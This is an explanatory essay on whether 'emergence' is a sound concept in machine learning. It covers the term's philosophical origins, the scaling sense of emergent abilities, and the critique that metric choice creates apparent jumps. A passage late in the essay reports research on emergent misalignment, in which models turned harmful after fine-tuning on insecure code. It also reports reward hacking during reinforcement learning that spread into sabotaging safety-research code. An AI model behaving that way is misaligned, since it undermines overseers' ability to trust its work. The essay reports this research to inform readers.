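# Emergence in machine learning: what the word means and whether it names a reliable scientific concept

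## What does "emergence" mean, and how did the word reach machine learning?

A system shows emergence when it has properties that its parts lack. For example, water is wet, although a single water molecule is not. Philosophers have argued about such properties since the nineteenth century. Machine-learning researchers began using the word widely only in the 2020s, and they use it for such different things that two researchers can disagree about whether the same system shows emergence.

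OpenAI built the language model GPT-3 in several sizes. The smaller versions scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, mostly adding and subtracting three-digit numbers, but the version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did far better. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) counted this skill as an emergent ability because the smaller models lacked it and nobody could have extrapolated it from their scores.

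*On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (Zichao Wei, 2026) describes a square grid of cells, with only 18,658 parameters in all, trained to tell well-formed arithmetic expressions from malformed ones. Every cell starts at zero and updates by the same learned rule, which reads only nearby cells. An orderly pattern grew across the grid, and Wei considers this emergence proper. He calls the kind attributed to GPT-3 "not a reliable scientific concept" because a different scoring rule can make the jump in performance disappear.

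Both papers cite the same four-page essay from 1972 as the root of their usage. It supports each of them less than they suggest.

### From chemistry to "More Is Different"

In 1843, John Stuart Mill distinguished effects that are the sum of what each cause would have done alone, such as the result of two forces pushing on a body, from effects that are not, which he called "heteropathic". He observed in the chapter *Of the Composition of Causes* that water, for example, shows no trace of the properties of hydrogen or oxygen. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergence* recounts that G. H. Lewes called effects of this second kind "emergent" in 1875. He contrasted them with "resultant" effects, such as the weight of an object, which is the sum of the weights of its parts.

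C. D. Broad made the idea much stricter in 1925. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, he called a property of a whole emergent if nobody could deduce it, "even in theory", from complete knowledge of the parts in isolation or in other combinations. He imagined a "mathematical archangel" who knows all of physics and can do any calculation but still could not predict what it is like to see a colour. Broad also counted the behaviour of chemical compounds as emergent, while granting that this would change if somebody reduced it to physics. Quantum mechanics began to do this in the late 1920s by explaining the chemical bond, and emergence went out of fashion until work on complex systems revived it in the 1970s. Chemistry had counted as emergent because nobody could yet do the calculation. That is a weak basis for a scientific category, and any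 definition that rests on what researchers cannot currently predict is open to the same problem.

In *More Is Different*, the physicist Philip Anderson (1972) took a different position from Broad's. He accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same fundamental laws, but disagreed with the many colleagues who concluded that everything else could be reconstructed from them. He argued that each level of organisation, from many-body physics through chemistry and cell biology to psychology, needs its own laws and concepts, and that finding them takes as much imagination as the level below did. His best example was superconductivity, which physicists took 30 years to explain after they had all the fundamental laws they needed.

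Anderson's account of how new behaviour arises rests on broken symmetry. A law has a symmetry if it stays the same under some change of viewpoint, such as reflection in a mirror. An ammonia molecule is a small pyramid with nitrogen at the tip and three hydrogens at the base, and the laws of physics are the same for both orientations. Through a quantum effect, the nitrogen can pass to the other side of the hydrogens, so the pyramid turns inside out about 30 billion times a second, and a truly stationary state is an equal mixture of both orientations. Anderson then considered larger systems. Hydrogen phosphide, twice as heavy, flips at a tenth of the rate. Phosphorus trifluoride, heavier still, does not flip at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule of about 40 atoms stays left-handed or right-handed for good. In some crystals, the flip would take longer than the age of the universe. The laws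 are still symmetrical but the matter is not, and familiar properties such as the rigidity of solids depend on this.

Very large systems also undergo phase transitions. A phase transition is a change in the organisation of a physical system at a critical value of some variable, as when water freezes. In iron, the atoms act as tiny magnets. Above about 770 °C they point in all directions and cancel out, and below that temperature they line up. Physicists track this change with an order parameter, a quantity that measures the structure formed. For iron this is the net magnetisation, which is zero above the critical temperature and grows as the metal cools below it. The change is perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large system. In a finite one it is spread over a narrow range of the variable. Anderson's phrase "mathematically sharp" refers to the infinite limit.

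The sharp changes in Anderson's essay happen when conditions change in a body that is already enormous. Adding atoms does not produce a jump, and the flipping slows gradually along the series from ammonia to sugar. Anderson does not use the word "emergence" in the essay or require that parts follow local rules with nothing directing them from outside, even when he speculates about DNA and human speech.

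So neither side of the machine-learning dispute uses "emergence" quite as Anderson did, though both claim him as a source. Zichao Wei cites Anderson for the "original sense" of the word but sets four conditions (local connections, one shared rule, no external coordination, simultaneous updates) that neither Anderson nor Lewes stated. Jason Wei and colleagues are closer to Anderson's general idea that more of something can bring something different. But they tie emergence to a threshold in model size that extrapolation from smaller models would miss. Anderson's "more" was the number of interacting particles, and training a network for longer or on more text adds no parts to it.

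### Weak and strong emergence

Philosophers now classify emergence by how strongly a phenomenon resists derivation. *Varieties of Emergence* (Chalmers, 2002) calls a phenomenon strongly emergent when truths about it are not deducible, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. Broad's archangel illustrates the same idea. Chalmers thought consciousness was the only clear case.

*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) defines a less demanding kind of emergence. It considers a system made of small parts, with a rule for how the states of those parts change over time. A large-scale state of the system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule and the external conditions (such as the starting state), but only by simulating the system step by step. Bedau's example was the Game of Life, a grid on which a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and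 a live cell survives only with two or three live neighbours. Some patterns are easy to predict, such as the five-cell "glider", which moves one cell diagonally every four steps forever. Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, throws off debris and gliders in all directions, and the only known way to find out whether its growth ends is to run it. It settles down after 1,103 steps. A being with unlimited calculating speed would reach the answer sooner but would still have to go through the steps.

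Chalmers used the same term more loosely, for a high-level phenomenon that is unexpected given the low-level principles. The fate of the R pentomino still meets Bedau's definition after someone has looked it up, because deriving it takes a simulation, but it no longer surprises that person. Chalmers accepted that emergence in his sense is partly psychological, because it depends on what an observer finds interesting and hard to anticipate, while Bedau's test depends on which derivations exist.

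The debate in machine learning is only about weak kinds of emergence. A language model is a computer program, so anyone with the hardware can calculate its output from its parameters and input. The parameters in turn follow from the training text, the training procedure and the random choices made during training. Chalmers listed connectionist networks, an older name for neural networks, with the Game of Life as cases where the high-level behaviour can be deduced. Bedau found strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic" and saw no thriving research programme that used it. He named connectionist modelling as one of the sciences where weak emergence is common.

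Weak emergence does not settle the dispute, however, because Bedau's test is too easy to pass. As with a large language model, the only general way to find out what a small one will answer is to run it. The small model's failure at addition is therefore arguably as emergent as the large model's success, and anyone who wants to call only the success emergent needs a narrower definition.

### How a language model learns, and how researchers score it

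A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which start out as random numbers. A number called the seed determines those starting values and the other random choices made during training.

The training program then goes through a very large body of text. At each position it computes a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually follows. With natural logarithms, a probability of one half gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. The average penalty is the training loss. The program works out which way a small change to each parameter would lower the loss, adjusts all the parameters slightly in those directions, and moves on to the next batch.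 Nobody writes in a rule for addition, so if the model ends up able to add, it is because adding helped to predict text.

Scale means the size of a model and its training, measured by the number of parameters, the amount of data (in tokens) and the amount of computation (in arithmetic operations). A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. The 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which makes roughly 2.3 × 10²² operations. Parameters and computation usually rise together within one family of models but not necessarily across families, so "larger model" is ambiguous unless the measure is specified. Wei and colleagues point out that DeepMind's Chinchilla has a quarter as many parameters as its predecessor, Gopher, but took a similar amount of computation to train.

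As scale grows, the loss falls along a smooth curve, and a formula fitted to that curve is called a scaling law. In the simplest scaling law, the loss is proportional to C⁻ᵇ, where C is the amount of computation and b is a small constant. If b is 0.05, every tenfold increase in computation reduces the loss by about 11 per cent. Such curves have held over more than seven orders of magnitude, so a laboratory can forecast a model's loss before training it.

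The loss, however, averages over all kinds of text, and people mostly want to know whether a model can do a particular task. To find out, they use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a metric, which is the rule that turns the model's outputs into a score. Metrics differ greatly in how much partial progress they capture, and much of the dispute over emergent abilities is about this difference. If the question is 347 + 586, for example, an exact-match metric gives a point only for "933", and "932" gets the same zero as a random word. A metric based on the probability the model gave to "933" would rise long before the model first answered correctly.

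### The word enters machine learning

Neural-network researchers used the word "emergent" decades before large language models existed. Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, asked whether useful computation could arise spontaneously among many simple neurons, as magnetic domains arise among atoms. His network, which he simulated with 30 and 100 neurons, could recover a whole stored memory from a fragment. He used "emergent" to describe a collective property of the interacting neurons that no single neuron has. This meaning did not involve a size threshold, and the number of memories the network could hold grew in proportion to the number of neurons, at about 0.15 per neuron.

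*On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (Steinhardt, 2021), a short post from October 2021, shows the shift in meaning. A long report by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues on foundation models (large models that developers train once and then adapt to many tasks) had described emergence as behaviour that is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". Steinhardt replied that this was closer to the definition of a self-organising system, and proposed using "emergence" for qualitative changes in behaviour that arise from varying a quantitative parameter. Two examples were ice melting as the temperature rises and GPT-3's arithmetic, which had appeared over a 30-fold increase in model size. Unlike many later users of the word, Steinhardt recognised the two meanings and openly chose between them.

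The definition became well known through Steinhardt's January 2022 essay *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, which opens by citing Anderson. The definition resembles a remark by Marx, quoted near the end of Anderson's own essay, that quantitative differences become qualitative ones. Steinhardt warned that people who forecast AI by extending trends will miss behaviour that doesn't appear in those trends. Steinhardt counted both sudden and gradual changes as emergence. For example, enough uranium packed together starts a nuclear reaction abruptly, while labour specialises gradually as a population grows. Steinhardt called the sudden kind a "phase transition".

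Later in 2022, Wei and colleagues adapted the formula to say that emergence occurs when "quantitative changes in a system result in qualitative changes in behavior", and then narrowed it to abilities that large models have and smaller ones lack. They also brought back the idea of suddenness by describing the typical curve, which is near chance up to some threshold and well above chance afterwards, as a phase transition. For a phase transition in iron, physicists can name what has become ordered and measure it with an order parameter. But a curve of test scores against scale has no such quantity attached, and one cannot tell from it whether anything inside the network has reorganised.

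Machine learning cannot simply borrow a finished definition of emergence from physics. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, a review that runs from physics to computer science, takes novelty as the one defining characteristic, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack. Self-organisation, unpredictability and discontinuity often accompany novelty, but according to McKenzie nobody has established that any of them is necessary or sufficient for emergence. Novelty alone is too broad a criterion for machine learning because almost everything has it. Chalmers noted that filing cabinets and decks of cards would qualify. The disagreement over neural networks is about which further criteria to add.

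Researchers use "emergence" in three senses. In the scaling sense, an ability is emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so that nobody could have extrapolated it from the smaller ones; GPT-3's addition is the standard example. The self-organisation sense requires a system to develop ordered structure through local interactions between its parts, with no outside direction, as Zichao Wei reports for the grid. The coarse-graining sense, which comes from complex-systems science, requires a system to reorganise so that a few high-level variables predict its behaviour without the low-level details, much as pressure, volume and temperature describe a gas without mentioning its molecules. Neither a jump in a test score nor an orderly pattern by itself establishes that a system has reorganised in this way.

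## What do machine-learning researchers call emergent?

Most machine-learning researchers use the word in the scaling sense. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) found that academic papers use Wei and colleagues' definition more than any other.

Under that definition, smaller models must lack the ability and larger models must have it. In practice, this means that smaller models score about as well as guessing would, and larger models score well above that. Guessing gets 25 per cent on a multiple-choice test with four options, and almost nothing when the model has to write out the answer. Wei and colleagues then infer that nobody could have predicted the ability by extrapolating from the smaller models.

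That inference is premature. Forecasters can't predict an ability from near-zero scores alone, but the same models may be improving steadily on another measure, such as the probability they give to the right answer. Whether anyone could have predicted the ability depends on what people measured and what forecasting methods they had.

The definition does not require an ability to appear suddenly. An ability that rose gradually from chance over a thousandfold increase in model size would satisfy it. But many readers took the steep rise in Wei and colleagues' typical curve to be the main point. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, summarise the claim as a sharp increase in accuracy that earlier scaling laws had not predicted.

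### The evidence from 2022

Wei and colleagues gathered most of their cases from other people's work. Many of these cases used few-shot prompting, in which the model receives a few solved examples and then answers a new question without further training. Their main evidence came from eight tasks tested across five families of models.

MMLU, for example, is a collection of multiple-choice tests in 57 subjects. Models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on average, and models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions chosen because GPT-3 tended to get them wrong, no GPT-3 model beat chance, and only the largest Gopher model did.

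The most instructive case is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suspected this was because the model reads text only from left to right, and they suggested building one of similar size that reads in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without that change. A lack of improvement as models grow is therefore only weak evidence that larger models of the same design won't acquire an ability.

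Wei and colleagues applied the term "emergent" to techniques as well as tasks. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, beat ordinary prompting only once models reached roughly 100 billion parameters. Training a model to write its working on a "scratchpad" helped with eight-digit addition from 40 million parameters upwards. The thresholds in the paper range from 40 million to 540 billion parameters, so "large" has no fixed meaning in this literature.

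Even the standard example, three-digit addition, is not clear-cut. Berti and colleagues give figures from Deep Ganguli and colleagues (2022) of about 1 per cent correct at 6 billion parameters, 8 per cent at 13 billion and 80 per cent at 175 billion. Wei and colleagues list three-digit addition and subtraction as emerging at 13 billion. An 8 per cent score is far better than guessing, since the sum of two three-digit numbers can take about 1,800 values, but few people would say that a model with that score could add. Most of the improvement came between 13 and 175 billion parameters, and GPT-3 had no version between those sizes.

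Berti and colleagues count 137 abilities in the full catalogue. About half come from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that many researchers contributed. Wei and colleagues sorted 210 of these tasks by the shape of their curves. They labelled 67 as emergent, of which 25 first appeared with GPT-3 or Google's LaMDA and 42 only with PaLM. Performance improved smoothly on another 58, every model failed at 45, and 40 fitted none of these patterns. Two of the co-authors assigned the labels by judgement, because "near-random" has no agreed cut-off. Small changes to a task could move it from one group to another. For example, "modified arithmetic" is on the emergent list, but five versions of "simple arithmetic" are on the smooth one.

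The co-authors also looked for what the emergent tasks had in common and found no clear trend. Logical and causal reasoning were not especially well represented, and arithmetic had a relatively low share of emergent tasks. Members of a good scientific category usually share more than the property that defines it, but researchers could infer almost nothing about a task from its being emergent except the shape of its curve.

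The BIG-bench paper had tried to measure such jumps with a score called "breakthroughness". One formula of this kind divides the difference between a model family's highest and lowest scores by the median change from one model size to the next. Berti and colleagues give the example of four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent. The range is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the result is 8.5. The formula needs many sizes to work. If a family has only three sizes and its scores rise throughout, the result cannot exceed 2, however steep the jump, because the median is the average of the two steps. The measure also differed from human judgement on some tasks. The BIG-bench paper classed identifying chemical elements from the periodic table as a breakthrough task, but Wei and colleagues labelled it as smooth.

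Few of the families had enough sizes to show the shape of a curve:

| Model family | Number of sizes | Smallest (parameters) | Second largest | Largest | Ratio of the two largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 8 | 125 million | 13 billion | 175 billion | 13 |
| LaMDA | 13 | 2.1 million | 69 billion | 137 billion | 2 |
| Gopher | 4 | 417 million | 7.1 billion | 280 billion | 39 |
| Chinchilla | 4 | 417 million | 7.1 billion | 70 billion | 10 |
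| PaLM | 3 | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion | 9 |
| Anthropic's model | 4 | 800 million | 12 billion | 52 billion | 4 |

Gopher's success on TruthfulQA could have begun anywhere between 7 and 280 billion parameters or grown gradually over that range, and the plot would look the same. Sun and Wang (2025), whose study Berti and colleagues describe, analysed far more models, using public leaderboard scores for 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. They found no sharp transition on any of the twelve. However, pooling so many models can hide jumps, because the average will rise gradually if each family improves suddenly but at a different size.

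These models also differed in ways other than size. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while LaMDA and GPT-3, both more than twice as large, did not. Wei and colleagues suggested that better training data and differences in design might explain this. They also reported that fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data, at first taught only models with at least 68 billion parameters to follow instructions. Another team soon got similar results with an 11-billion-parameter model. OpenAI then used human feedback to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose answers human raters preferred to those of much larger models. Wei and colleagues accepted that the scale at which an ability emerges is not fixed.

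All these models date from 2022 or earlier, and their developers have since replaced them. The catalogue is best read as a record of what a few model families could do with the training methods of the time.

### Six meanings and their problems

By 2024, researchers were using "emergent" in several other senses. In *Position*, a critique of common claims about language models, Rogers and Luccioni (2024) collected four uses of the word, split one of them in two, and found fault with all of them.

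Some papers call an ability emergent because the model learned it from its pre-training data, the general text used to train it before any specialised training. Rogers and Luccioni point out that this is what successful training does, and that "learned properties" would be a clearer name.

Rogers and Luccioni have two complaints about Wei and colleagues' definition. First, other teams had got good few-shot results from smaller models, although Rogers and Luccioni admit that those models received a lot of extra help. Second, if the training data contained text similar to the test, a larger model would do better simply because it can absorb more of that text. The second complaint seems weaker to the extent that it concerns why larger models do better, because the difference between the models would still be there.

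Other researchers add that the change must be sharp and unpredictable. Rogers and Luccioni accept that the choice of metric can create the sharpness, but they think the shortage of model sizes is an even bigger problem, and they expect that intermediate sizes would fill in a smooth curve. Jason Wei had acknowledged the shortage in 2023 but argued that abilities still differ, because developers can extrapolate some from models a thousand times smaller but cannot extrapolate others even from models half the size. Rogers and Luccioni reply that the thousandfold example comes from GPT-4, whose developers knew in advance which test they wanted to forecast and had worked to make the model's scaling predictable. Nobody had done that for BIG-bench, so the contrast may partly reflect a difference in effort.

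The oldest of these uses comes from the report on foundation models by Bommasani and colleagues, who called GPT-3's few-shot learning emergent because nobody had specifically trained the model for it or anticipated it. Rogers and Luccioni think this could mean either of two things.

"Emergent" could mean that the developers did not know the training data covered the ability. In that case, they write, training a language model is "a very expensive method to discover what data exists on the Web". ChatGPT can produce plausible (though often illegal) chess moves, which is not surprising given how many chess games people have posted online. Oddly, under this definition an ability could also stop being emergent because a developer read more of the training data.

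"Emergent" could also mean that the training data contained nothing relevant to the ability. This would be a much more impressive kind of emergence, but it is very hard to establish. Someone would have to show that nothing in the training set could have taught the model the skill. Companies keep the training data of most commercial models secret, so outsiders cannot search it. When the data is public, outsiders can search it, but a search for exact matches misses the same puzzle with different names, or a worked solution to a problem of the same type.

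Writing a new test does not solve this, because a new question can still closely resemble an old one. Rogers and Luccioni cite a finding that about 30 per cent of the test questions in three popular question-answering benchmarks had near-duplicates in the benchmarks' own training sets. Those sets are tiny compared with a language model's training data. They add that OpenAI may have trained its models on the tricky test questions that researchers sent to GPT-3. They conclude that there is no evidence for emergence in this sense and that believing in it may be wishful thinking.

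Researchers have since made some progress on the search problem. Berti and colleagues describe a study by Wang and colleagues (2025) of Pythia, a family of models trained on a public body of text. Wang's team counted how often related phrases from a task's questions and answers occurred together in that text, and compared the counts with the probabilities the models gave to their outputs. For trivia questions, the correlation grew with model size and exceeded 0.35 in the 12-billion-parameter model. For school mathematics problems and translation, it fell as the models grew. The larger models apparently relied more on remembered phrases for trivia and less for mathematics, though the training text may still have contained mathematics to learn from.

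A definition of emergence that requires a complete absence of relevant training data is probably too strict. A model that has seen many sums and can then do sums it has never seen has learned more than a list of answers. Abilities extend beyond their training examples to different degrees, and researchers can measure how far by making test problems progressively less like the training data.

Rogers and Luccioni also considered the philosophical meaning of emergence, in which a whole depends on its parts but is distinct from them. They think language models qualify, because nobody can yet explain what a model has learned by looking at its parameters. But they note that the same is true of a simple network that sorts text into positive and negative, so this meaning doesn't distinguish language models from simpler networks. Bedau's weak emergence also fails to distinguish them.

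### Is in-context learning behind most of the list?

Few-shot tests depend on in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a task from its prompt without any change to its parameters. If small models are bad at this, they will fail every test that relies on it. Dozens of abilities could then seem to emerge as models grow, when only in-context learning has emerged.

Lu and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on 22 tasks with models from four families: GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon. According to Berti and colleagues, once Lu's team removed the solved examples from the prompts, the models did only slightly better than guessing on 20 of the 22 tasks. The exceptions were a test of knowledge about Hinduism, which depends on memory, and a test of the grammar of nonsense words. Only the Hinduism task is on Wei and colleagues' list of emergent tasks. Lu and colleagues concluded that in-context learning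 accounts for most of the supposed emergent abilities, and that instruction tuning (fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions) improves scores without producing genuine reasoning.

Berti and colleagues reply that models have improved enormously since then. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solved 96.4 per cent of the problems in GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics. This is a good reason not to apply Lu's conclusion about reasoning to current models, but it does not refute what Lu's team found about the older models on which the 2022 catalogue was based.

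The explanation is attractive because it reduces many puzzles to one, but that one still needs explaining and also seems to depend on model size. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models examples with the labels swapped, such as positive film reviews marked "negative". Small models mostly stuck to the usual meanings, while larger ones could adopt the new labels if they saw enough examples.

In-context learning, too, depends on more than model size. Rogers and Luccioni cite results by Chan and colleagues (2022) which suggest that it develops only when the training sequences are similar in structure to the test sequences. Singh and colleagues (2023) found that it can appear during training and then fade as training continues, even though the model's number of parameters stays the same.

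### "Emergent" without a comparison of sizes

More recent work often uses "emergent" for changes unrelated to model size. A well-known example is "emergent misalignment", a broad worsening of a model's behaviour after fine-tuning on a narrow task. Berti and colleagues report that in the original experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code in about 20 per cent of cases. The figure was about 50 per cent for the more capable GPT-4.1.

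The relevant comparison in this experiment is between the same model before and after fine-tuning. "Emergent" here means that the model acquired a broad tendency that the fine-tuning data did not directly demonstrate. This is close to the idea of an ability that nobody explicitly trained for, but it is easier to check than usual because a fine-tuning set is small enough for people to read. The claim does not extend to the pre-training data, which must contain plenty of harmful advice.

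Berti and colleagues see a link to the scaling sense because emergent misalignment was stronger in the more capable model. But they report that Turner and colleagues (2025) produced it in models with only half a billion parameters. It therefore does not fit Wei and colleagues' definition very well, since that definition requires smaller models to lack the behaviour.

Emergent misalignment can still appear suddenly. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained a model with reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards some of the model's outputs and training makes those outputs more likely. They gave the model information about ways to cheat, then rewarded it for passing the automatic tests in real programming tasks. The rate of cheating stayed near zero for about 50 training steps and then rose steeply. Misaligned behaviour in different situations, such as sabotaging code for safety research,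 rose with it. This jump happened over training time in a model of constant size.

Researchers also describe reasoning as emerging from reinforcement learning. Ye and colleagues (2025) rewarded models for correct answers and separately for exploration, which in its simplest form meant favouring longer answers with explicit steps. The models began to check their work, backtrack after mistakes and try other approaches, and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters improved by 23 per cent on a mathematics benchmark. When the team rewarded the same models only for correct answers, these behaviours appeared in just one of the combinations of model and subject they tried. It is debatable how emergent the result is, because checking and backtracking are obvious ways to make an answer longer.

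Models later improved in this way on one task in the 2022 catalogue. No model at the time beat chance on BIG-bench's version of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids. On a later version of the benchmark, Berti and colleagues give scores of 5 per cent for GPT-4o, 13 per cent for OpenAI's o1 and 88 per cent for its successor o3. They attribute the improvement to more reinforcement learning and more computation while the model is answering. Wei and colleagues had called the unsolved tasks "prime candidates for future emergence", and models did later gain the ability to do this one. But it counts as emergence in their sense only if the number of parameters or the amount of training computation caused the improvement, and OpenAI has not published those figures for o1 and o3.

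Researchers also use "emergent" for behaviour that arises in groups of models. Ashery and colleagues (2025) had up to 200 copies of a language model play a game in which randomly matched pairs tried to choose the same name for something. The group settled on one name, although each copy had access only to its own games and nobody coordinated them. The group could also develop a preference for certain names when the individual models had none. This is emergence in the self-organisation sense, with whole language models as the interacting parts.

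Berti and colleagues' survey covers all of these and uses "emergence" in more than one sense. Most of it follows Wei and colleagues' definition, but the chapter on harmful behaviour explicitly drops model size from the definition and uses the word for any ability that develops implicitly. Berti and colleagues also favour a stricter test, which requires finding a mechanism inside the network that explains the ability. They note that most of the 137 abilities have never been tested this way.

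### How papers support their claims

de Wynter (2024), in *Awes, Laws, and Flaws From Today’s LLM Research*, examined more than 2,000 papers released between 2020 and 2024. GPT-4o read the papers and recorded whether each one claimed emergence, included statistical tests, broke down its errors and so on. Among the papers that claimed both record-breaking results and emergent abilities, only a quarter had statistical tests or a breakdown of errors. Claims of emergence were common, though they became less so between 2023 and 2024.

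The lack of tests matters because some of the evidence comes from very few questions. The BIG-bench task on logical arguments, which is on the emergent list, has only 32. If a model's true accuracy is 50 per cent, its score on 32 questions has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Two equally good models could easily score 12 points apart by chance, and on a plot with one model at each size, that difference would look like progress or decline.

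However, emergence researchers may be no more careless than their colleagues. De Wynter found statistical tests in only about a quarter of all the papers that claimed record-breaking results. GPT-4o, which labelled the papers, also made mistakes. It was right about claims of emergence in 83 of the 100 papers that de Wynter checked by hand, compared with an average of 92 per cent across all the criteria.

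GPT-4o had only to judge whether a paper contained "claims of emergence", and its instructions did not define the term. It would therefore have counted both a paper about a jump between two model sizes and a paper about a model that learned to check its own work.

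## Do sudden jumps in ability survive a change of measure?

Many sudden jumps disappear when ability is measured differently. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps reported in 2022 came mainly from researchers' choice of metrics. A model can get steadily better at producing each token of an answer while its score for whole answers stays near zero and then climbs.

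They take "emergent abilities" to mean sharp and unpredictable changes in a model's outputs on a particular task as scale grows. This is narrower than Wei and colleagues' definition, which does not require suddenness. Their argument is therefore about the shape of the curves, and it doesn't change the fact that GPT-3 could add and its smaller versions mostly could not.

Both sides already knew that different metrics could give different curves. Wei and colleagues had examined six BIG-bench tasks on which LaMDA seemed to improve suddenly. Versions with up to 27 billion parameters scored close to random, but larger versions had lower loss on the correct answers even within that range. Wei and colleagues kept the tasks on their list anyway, because the falling loss gave no simple way to predict when the scores would rise. Schaeffer and colleagues turned the observation into a formula and tested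 its predictions.

### From smooth progress to a steep curve

The argument starts by assuming that a model's loss per token on some task follows a scaling law, (N/c)⁻ᵃ, where N is the number of parameters and a and c are positive constants. Since the loss is −log p, the probability p of getting a token right is exp(−loss), which rises smoothly towards 1 as N grows.

Now suppose that the correct answer has L tokens and the metric is exact match, so the model has to get every token right. If its errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of a point is p multiplied by itself L times, or pᴸ. For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

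| Loss per token | p, chance that one token is right | p¹⁰, chance that the whole answer is right | Expected number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 0.36 | 0.00004 | 6.4 |
| 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.006 | 4.0 |
| 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

The loss roughly halves from each row to the next. Under this scaling law, halving the loss always requires multiplying the number of parameters by the same factor, so five models with these losses would be about evenly spaced on the logarithmic axis that researchers normally use. If we plotted exact match, the first two models would look like zero and the other three would climb to 60 per cent, but if we plotted wrong tokens, each model would be clearly better than the one before.

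The last column approximates token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. This is about L × (1 − p), so it falls linearly as p rises.

The longer the answer, the larger the model at which accuracy starts to rise. Because pᴸ equals exp(−L × loss), requiring ten tokens instead of one has the same effect as multiplying the loss by ten. On a logarithmic axis, this shifts the whole curve towards larger models without changing its shape. The curve for one-token answers also has a flat stretch, but at much smaller model sizes. The size at which an ability seems to appear therefore depends partly on the length of the answers, and there may be nothing special about a model of that size.

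On multiple-choice tests, the usual metric gives a point if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option. With two options, raising that option's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the score on the question from zero to one. The score on the whole test jumps only if many questions change in this way at about the same model size. If they change at different sizes, the average rises gradually.

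Schaeffer and colleagues accept that errors on different tokens are not independent, but reply that their curves still resemble the published ones. The first step of their argument is weaker, because scaling laws describe the average loss.

 

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) points out that the loss on the answer to a particular question is a different quantity from the average loss. The average could fall smoothly even if the loss on addition problems stayed flat for a long time and then dropped. Researchers can only find out whether this happens by measuring the loss on each task.

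Small tests can also produce apparent jumps because they miss low success rates. A model with p = 0.6 gets about six in every thousand ten-token answers right. On a test of 100 questions, it has a 55 per cent chance of getting none right, in which case the plot will show zero. The model in the first row of the table would average one correct answer in about 27,000 questions.

### GPT-3's arithmetic under another metric

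Schaeffer and colleagues tested the formula on four versions of GPT-3, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They gave the models two solved examples and asked them to multiply two-digit numbers or add four-digit numbers. When the answer had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy stayed low for the smaller models and rose steeply for the largest. Token edit distance, which they calculated from the same outputs, improved steadily with size.

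They then generated more test questions. With enough of them, even the smallest model got more sums exactly right than expected by chance. Exact-match accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as pᴸ implies.

This is good evidence that the smaller models differed in ability, but weaker evidence that progress was smooth, because there were only four models and the largest was 26 times the size of the next largest.

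Token edit distance is also a questionable measure of addition, because it ignores place value. The answer to 10 + 11 is 21. If each digit is a token, the wrong answers 22 and 11 get the same score because each has one wrong digit, although 22 is off by one and 11 is off by ten. A model could produce 11 by copying the second number from the question. Some of the smooth improvement may therefore come from models learning the form of an answer, such as its number of digits, before they learn to add.

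The exact-match results avoid the problem with place value, but accuracy above chance still doesn't show that a model can add. A model that worked out the leading digits of a sum and guessed the last two would be right about once in a hundred times, which is far above chance for four-digit addition.

Jason Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023), objects to partial credit for a different reason. He argues that exact match measures what users want, since someone who asks ChatGPT for 15 + 23 wants 38. The answer 37 may be closer than −2.591, but Wei thinks any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary and would not help test whether the model can add.

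Exact match can fairly be defended as a measure of usefulness, since an accountant has no use for a model that gets nine digits out of ten right. But this defence does not refute Schaeffer and colleagues' main point, because a product can become useful suddenly while the skill behind it improves at a constant rate.

### The two metrics behind most of the BIG-bench cases

Schaeffer and colleagues could not query most of the other models on the 2022 list, so they analysed published results from BIG-bench, whose tasks use 39 preferred metrics. Using a formula for detecting jumps, they found possible emergence under at most five of those metrics. Jason Wei's hand-labelled list included emergent abilities under only four. Two metrics, multiple-choice grade and exact string match, accounted for more than 92 per cent of the abilities on that list.

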